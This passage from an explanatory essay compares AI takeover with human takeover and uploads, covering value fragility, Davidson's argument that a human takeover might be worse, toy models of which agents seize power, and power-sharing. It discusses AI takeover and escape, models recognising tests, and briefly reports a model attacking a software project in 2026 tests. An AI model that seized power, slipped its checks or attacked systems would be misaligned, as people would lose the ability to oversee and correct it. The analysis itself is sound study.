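The routes could also merge, because an upload could edit itself far more easily than a living person could. It might then combine the woman's risk of drift with an AI's ability to copy itself. The sceptical post gives a reason to doubt that this would be a safe way to build a superintelligence, which is that small chemical changes already alter personality and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. But as with an AI, an examiner could at least restore the upload from a saved copy if an edit went wrong.

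| | AI | Modified human | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Whatever training produces | Her own | The scanned person's, if the copy is faithful |
| Speed of gaining power | Possibly months | Probably decades by biological means | Slow while computing is expensive, possibly very fast later |
| Copying | Easy | Impossible | Easy after the first scan, but expensive at first |
| Drift | Retraining and new versions can change its values | Each edit may do unintended damage | Edits and experience change individuals, and selection changes the population |
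| Available checks | Repeated tests and inspection of its workings, though it may recognise a test | Friends, laws and her need for other people, but no saved copy | Repeated tests, saved copies and comparison with what people remember of the original |

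## Would power be safer with humans than with AIs?

An upload or an enhanced person would start with human values, which is the main reason to trust either with more power than we would give an AI. But people disagree about what makes a good future, and those who try to seize control of it are rarely the kindest. So it isn't obvious that the world would fare better under a human ruler than under an AI.

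### How close do values have to be?

The example of an AI that never gets bored, and so repeats its best day forever, comes from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which also describes two other minds. One enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it really does either. The other makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several parts of human value would ruin the future. Like Soares, he would welcome a galaxy full of strange minds but doesn't expect one to arise by accident.

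In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would least like to lose. He adds we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only those three. So even in his view, an agent could differ from us in many ways without being worthless to us.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that removing a value completely is a very specific kind of small difference. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but that doesn't make faces fragile. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever does. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but an AI that learned them from examples would probably get all of them slightly wrong instead. Grace doesn't know of any such slight error that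 would be a disaster.

This is a good reply if the AI produces typical examples of what it has learned, but it is less convincing if the AI searches for the most extreme example. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that an image-recognition network would label with near certainty, and found many that looked to people like static or abstract patterns. An AI that searched every possible future for the one that best fitted its idea of happiness might find something equally strange.

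According to a review of Grace's earlier post *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, we can't say whether value is fragile without specifying which errors the agent makes and what it does with its power. The same error could be fatal in an AI that maximises one fixed goal but harmless in one that lets people correct it. It is also unclear which errors are small, since two ideas that seem close to us might be far apart in how an AI represents the world.

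### Would other people's futures be any better?

Grace also points out that human values cover a range, because people would probably still disagree after thinking for as long as they liked. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse for you, on average, than some other person with the same power. She finds this reassuring. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* draws the more worrying conclusion that if slightly different values ruin the future, we should be afraid of other people too.

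He starts from the best general argument for fragility he has found, which AI researchers call *extremal Goodhart*. Two sets of values can agree in every situation we know and still disagree about which possible situation is best. Forethought gives the example of one person who thinks only pleasure matters and another who thinks what matters is people getting what they want. Both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might put everyone in a blissful haze with hardly any wishes left to satisfy, which would appall the second.

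This argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life of pleasant illusions, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness and the least suffering, get on well with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, even though the negative utilitarians' ideal universe might be empty.

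Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values are fatal, you can trust nobody but yourself, and not even yourself after you read a good book or fall in love, because your values might have shifted. He doesn't believe this conclusion, and he thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maker would. But anyone who uses value fragility to argue against AI has to explain why it doesn't also rule out trusting other people and their own future selves.

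One possible explanation is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. A surprising number of people who commented on drafts of Forethought's essay believed that even a dictator would work out what was good and then do it. The essay questions this, because people have done so little moral thinking that their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more. Small differences could grow, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot one degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but nearly two miles apart after a hundred miles.

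AI Impacts begins what it calls the human non-alignment argument with the concern that people who agree today might horrify one another if they had far more power. AI may give some people or groups that much power, so they might bring about a future that most others would consider a catastrophe.

AI Impacts lists two counterarguments. The first is that people's values might be fairly similar, perhaps once they had reflected. The second is that the argument applies to anything that makes people more powerful, so it doesn't show that AI is especially dangerous.

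The second counterargument would be stronger if AI were likely to spread power widely, as literacy did. But a ruler with AI workers and soldiers could do without the cooperation that every earlier ruler needed. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing which problems to work on, considers it fairly likely that AI will replace human workers and that a lead in AI development will be self-reinforcing. 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking by AI systems as the world's most pressing problem, and also puts extreme concentration of power among people in its highest category.

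### The case for fearing a human takeover more

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, compares the two dangers. Davidson considers both serious but leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

He begins by noting that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are unusually patient, honest and unselfish. He thinks the difference comes from how each was formed. Our ancestors often benefited from selfishness and cruelty, and people still get away with much of both because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can choose an AI's training data, reward it for kindness an enormous number of times, and monitor its behaviour and even some of its reasoning.

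A human ruler might also want revenge or enjoy other people's pain, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. An AI able to take over would be extremely competent, so it should avoid blunders such as carrying out a threat that ruins both sides. A human could also avoid such blunders by taking an AI's advice, but might ignore it.

Davidson sees a large weakness in his own argument. Future models may do most of their later training on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends only on success. That could produce drives like using resources efficiently and doing only what the task requires. If an AI with drives like these ruled the world, it might fill it with well-organised activity that is useful to no one. He suggests training such models in simulated companies instead, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and earn rewards for treating them well.

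Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged the comparison when they discussed *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One pointed out that people also talk more kindly than they act, and that models haven't yet faced the temptations people face. After Davidson wrote his note, a model attacked a real software project in 2026 tests, which strengthens this objection.

Davidson also expects AI systems to want things that people can at least understand, because humans and AI seem to divide the world into similar concepts. A critic replied that AI systems have often learned the wrong goal. For example, a program meant to find tumours learned to find the rulers in the photographs. This shows that an AI can learn a goal we understand but have no use for. It doesn't quite refute Davidson, though, because a ruler is an ordinary human concept.

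### Which agents would seize power?

Most people would never try to take over the world, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. Comparing an average person with an average AI is therefore misleading. Davidson instead asks what we would learn about an agent from knowing that it had seized power.

Suppose we could score every agent by how good a future it would create, with 0 for a future no better than an empty universe. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AI scores also follow a bell curve, with an average of 60, but their standard deviation is 30 because we know much less about what AI systems will want. If only agents with scores below 30 seize power, about 2% of people and 16% of AI systems do so. The people who seize power score 26 on average, and the AI systems that do score 14. Although AI systems score higher overall, their wider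 spread puts a much larger share of them far below 30.

Davidson draws a graph like this but argues that it omits how far an agent accepts limits, such as other people's rights and their attempts to correct it. Whether an agent takes over depends more on this than on how good its values are, since an agent with excellent values might seize power to act on them, and one with terrible values might respect the law. So an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach the AI to accept limits, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

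We can add this to the example. Let r be the correlation between having good values and accepting limits, and suppose the same shares of people and AI systems seize power as before. The average score of those that do is then

m − r × s × k

where m is the average for the whole group, s is its standard deviation, and k depends on how rare it is to seize power. For the shares above, k is about 2.4 for people and 1.5 for AI systems.

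| | Average of the whole group | Standard deviation | Average of those that seize power if r = 1 | Average of those that seize power if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 14 | 46 |

When r is 1, only bad values lead an agent to take over, as in the original example. When r is below about 0.45, the AI systems that take over are better than the people who do. The correlation could also be higher for people than for AI systems. Davidson expects a human who seized control of the world to be self-obsessed, manipulative and lacking in empathy, traits that would make a ruler both ambitious and bad. If r is 0.8 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, the people who take over score 31 and the AI systems score 46.

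All these numbers are invented, so we can't use them to judge which takeover would be worse. They do show that the answer depends on how widely AI values will vary and how strongly an AI's willingness to accept limits correlates with the rest of its character, and nobody has measured either.

In the LessWrong discussion, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right if it is easy to give an AI good values and wrong if it is hard. Suppose the two possibilities seem equally likely now, and that an AI would take over in 5% of the worlds where it is easy and 50% of those where it is hard. If a takeover happens, the chance that we live in a hard world rises to

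0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%

Even if an AI ruler would be wonderful in a world where alignment is easy, we probably don't live in one. Hubinger also expects alignment to become harder as training shifts towards rewarding results, a shift that worries Davidson too.

Another reader thought that anyone deciding whether to work on AI safety should compare narrow successes with narrow failures, because that is where one person's work could change the outcome. An AI that developers had very nearly got right would be more likely to keep some human values than a typical AI that took over.

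### What would a bad human ruler still want?

Several readers preferred even a terrible human ruler to an AI because he would want other people to exist. One commenter argued that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves others, whether to be loved or feared by them. Hardly any competent person seeks human extinction, but an AI with the wrong goals might cause it unintentionally.

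An opponent answered that every ruler so far has needed other people, so history doesn't show what one would do if he didn't. Hitler needed soldiers and officials, but the opponent thought he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he liked better. A dictator might also find AI companions funnier, more attractive and more loyal than human ones. The first commenter still saw a huge difference between a brutal regime and extinction, because people who survive may someday get a better government.

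Another reader expected distance to limit the damage, because cruel people mostly care about what happens near them. A dictator might make life awful for those he sees, somewhat bad for those he can easily reach, and fairly good in other galaxies, which he would ignore. But many people have strong views about how everyone everywhere should live. A ruler who wanted to live for as long as physics allows might also send machines to collect every galaxy's energy for himself.

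Sleep and death have at least limited the power of human rulers. Stalin's death in 1953 led to the release of more than a million prisoners within months. But a ruler with advanced AI could have machines keep watch all night, and might find a way to stop ageing.

People therefore seem more likely to survive under a human ruler than under an AI, since a human has motives for keeping them alive that an AI might lack entirely. But some of those motives are cruel, so people may live worse under a human. The experiment in which honesty failed to protect leaders from corruption suggests that choosing a decent ruler wouldn't reliably prevent this.

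Human and AI takeovers could also be hard to tell apart. A human who seized power over the world would rely on AI systems for most of their information and to carry out their decisions, and might gradually become a figurehead. An AI that seized power would probably start inside a company, with people helping it. Some precautions work against both kinds of takeover. For example, better security at AI companies makes it harder for an AI to escape and for a would-be dictator to steal one.

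### One ruler or many?

Carlsmith thinks comparing people with AI shows that much of the danger we imagine comes from giving any single agent total power. We live among people whose ideal universes we might hate, but this rarely matters because laws, elections and rivals keep them from building those universes. On this view, we should worry less about whether an AI's values exactly match ours and more about whether anyone, human or machine, could escape these checks.

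He warns against taking too much comfort from this. If many AI systems divided the world among themselves, some wanting staples and others thumbtacks, there would be no dictator, but there might be no room for people. Someone who cares about people must have enough power to protect them, but doesn't need all the power.

A reader of the essay objected to the idea that powerful agents with different values always make us worse off. Each new person has their own aims and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet life is probably no worse with eight billion people than it was with 800 million. Perhaps, then, billions of AI systems wouldn't have to make it worse either. The argument is partly right, but new people mostly want to trade with us and have no reason to unite against everyone already here. The reader accepted that AI systems might unite against us.

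*The value of moral diversity*, a later Forethought post, tries to estimate how many people should share power. It divides them into three types. A few want the right things and would devote most of their resources to them, even in distant galaxies. A few "rivals" are just as ambitious for something incompatible. The rest care mainly about what happens nearby and leave the distant galaxies to the other two types, who divide them equally per person. If one person in 10,000 belongs to each of the ambitious types, the model gives these results:

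| People who share power | Expected share of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% |

A single ruler almost certainly isn't one of the rare people who want the right things. A group of 10,000 people probably includes at least one, and adding more people beyond that makes little difference.

Larger groups can also support shared projects that each member values only slightly. Suppose each person values a unit of resources spent on a shared project a thousandth as much as a unit spent on a private one. Acting alone, nobody would contribute. But if 2,000 people agree to contribute one unit each, each gets something worth two units to them. Such a deal needs at least 1/m people, where m is the value each person places on a unit spent on the shared project relative to a unit spent on a private one.

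Sharing power among more people has dangers too. If one person could destroy everything, a bigger group is more likely to include someone who would. Groups may also threaten one another, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that carrying out such threats could leave the future worse than nothing. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that power would ideally be shared among 10,000 to a million people, allowing for potential destroyers and for limits on what people will trade. Its best guess is that the true figure is higher, because the models leave out some benefits of sharing power.

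The exact range means little, since the model's inputs are guesses. The model also treats people who share power as if they were picked at random. The members of a small group that staged a coup would probably have similar backgrounds and beliefs, so a hundred of them might add little more variety than one. But the model gives a reason to fear a small coup much more than a gradual rise in inequality. A lone dictator would also be surrounded by people afraid to argue with him, while even ten independent rulers could tell one another when they were wrong.

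### Disagreements about facts and about what is good

Much of the dispute between Davidson and his critics is about facts. They disagree about what future training will reward, whether an AI's kindness will last once nobody can correct it, and how strongly good values correlate with a willingness to accept limits. Better tests could narrow these disagreements, at least for AI systems that people can still control. Whether people would agree after long reflection is also partly a factual question, but nobody could answer it quickly.

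Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. For example, people could disagree about whether it would be worse for a tyrant to keep billions of people alive in fear or for an AI to kill everyone painlessly and fill the galaxy with something neither good nor bad. Some might prefer the tyrant because humanity would survive and could someday be free, while others might prefer the AI because nobody would suffer. In the LessWrong discussion, some readers thought almost nothing could be as bad as extinction, while others said they would rather die than live under certain people.

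People also disagree about how much a merely good future is worth. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most futures would fall far short of the best one. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it could be. According to the essay, such a view implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of an ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future that most people would call wonderful.

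Many people would refuse that gamble, and they may have the facts right. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could be our own world with all the pain removed, even if it sounds barren. Someone content with that world has less reason to care who controls distant galaxies and more reason to care whether the ruler leaves people on Earth alone. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves might reject both the kind AI and the kind dictator, however well either would rule.
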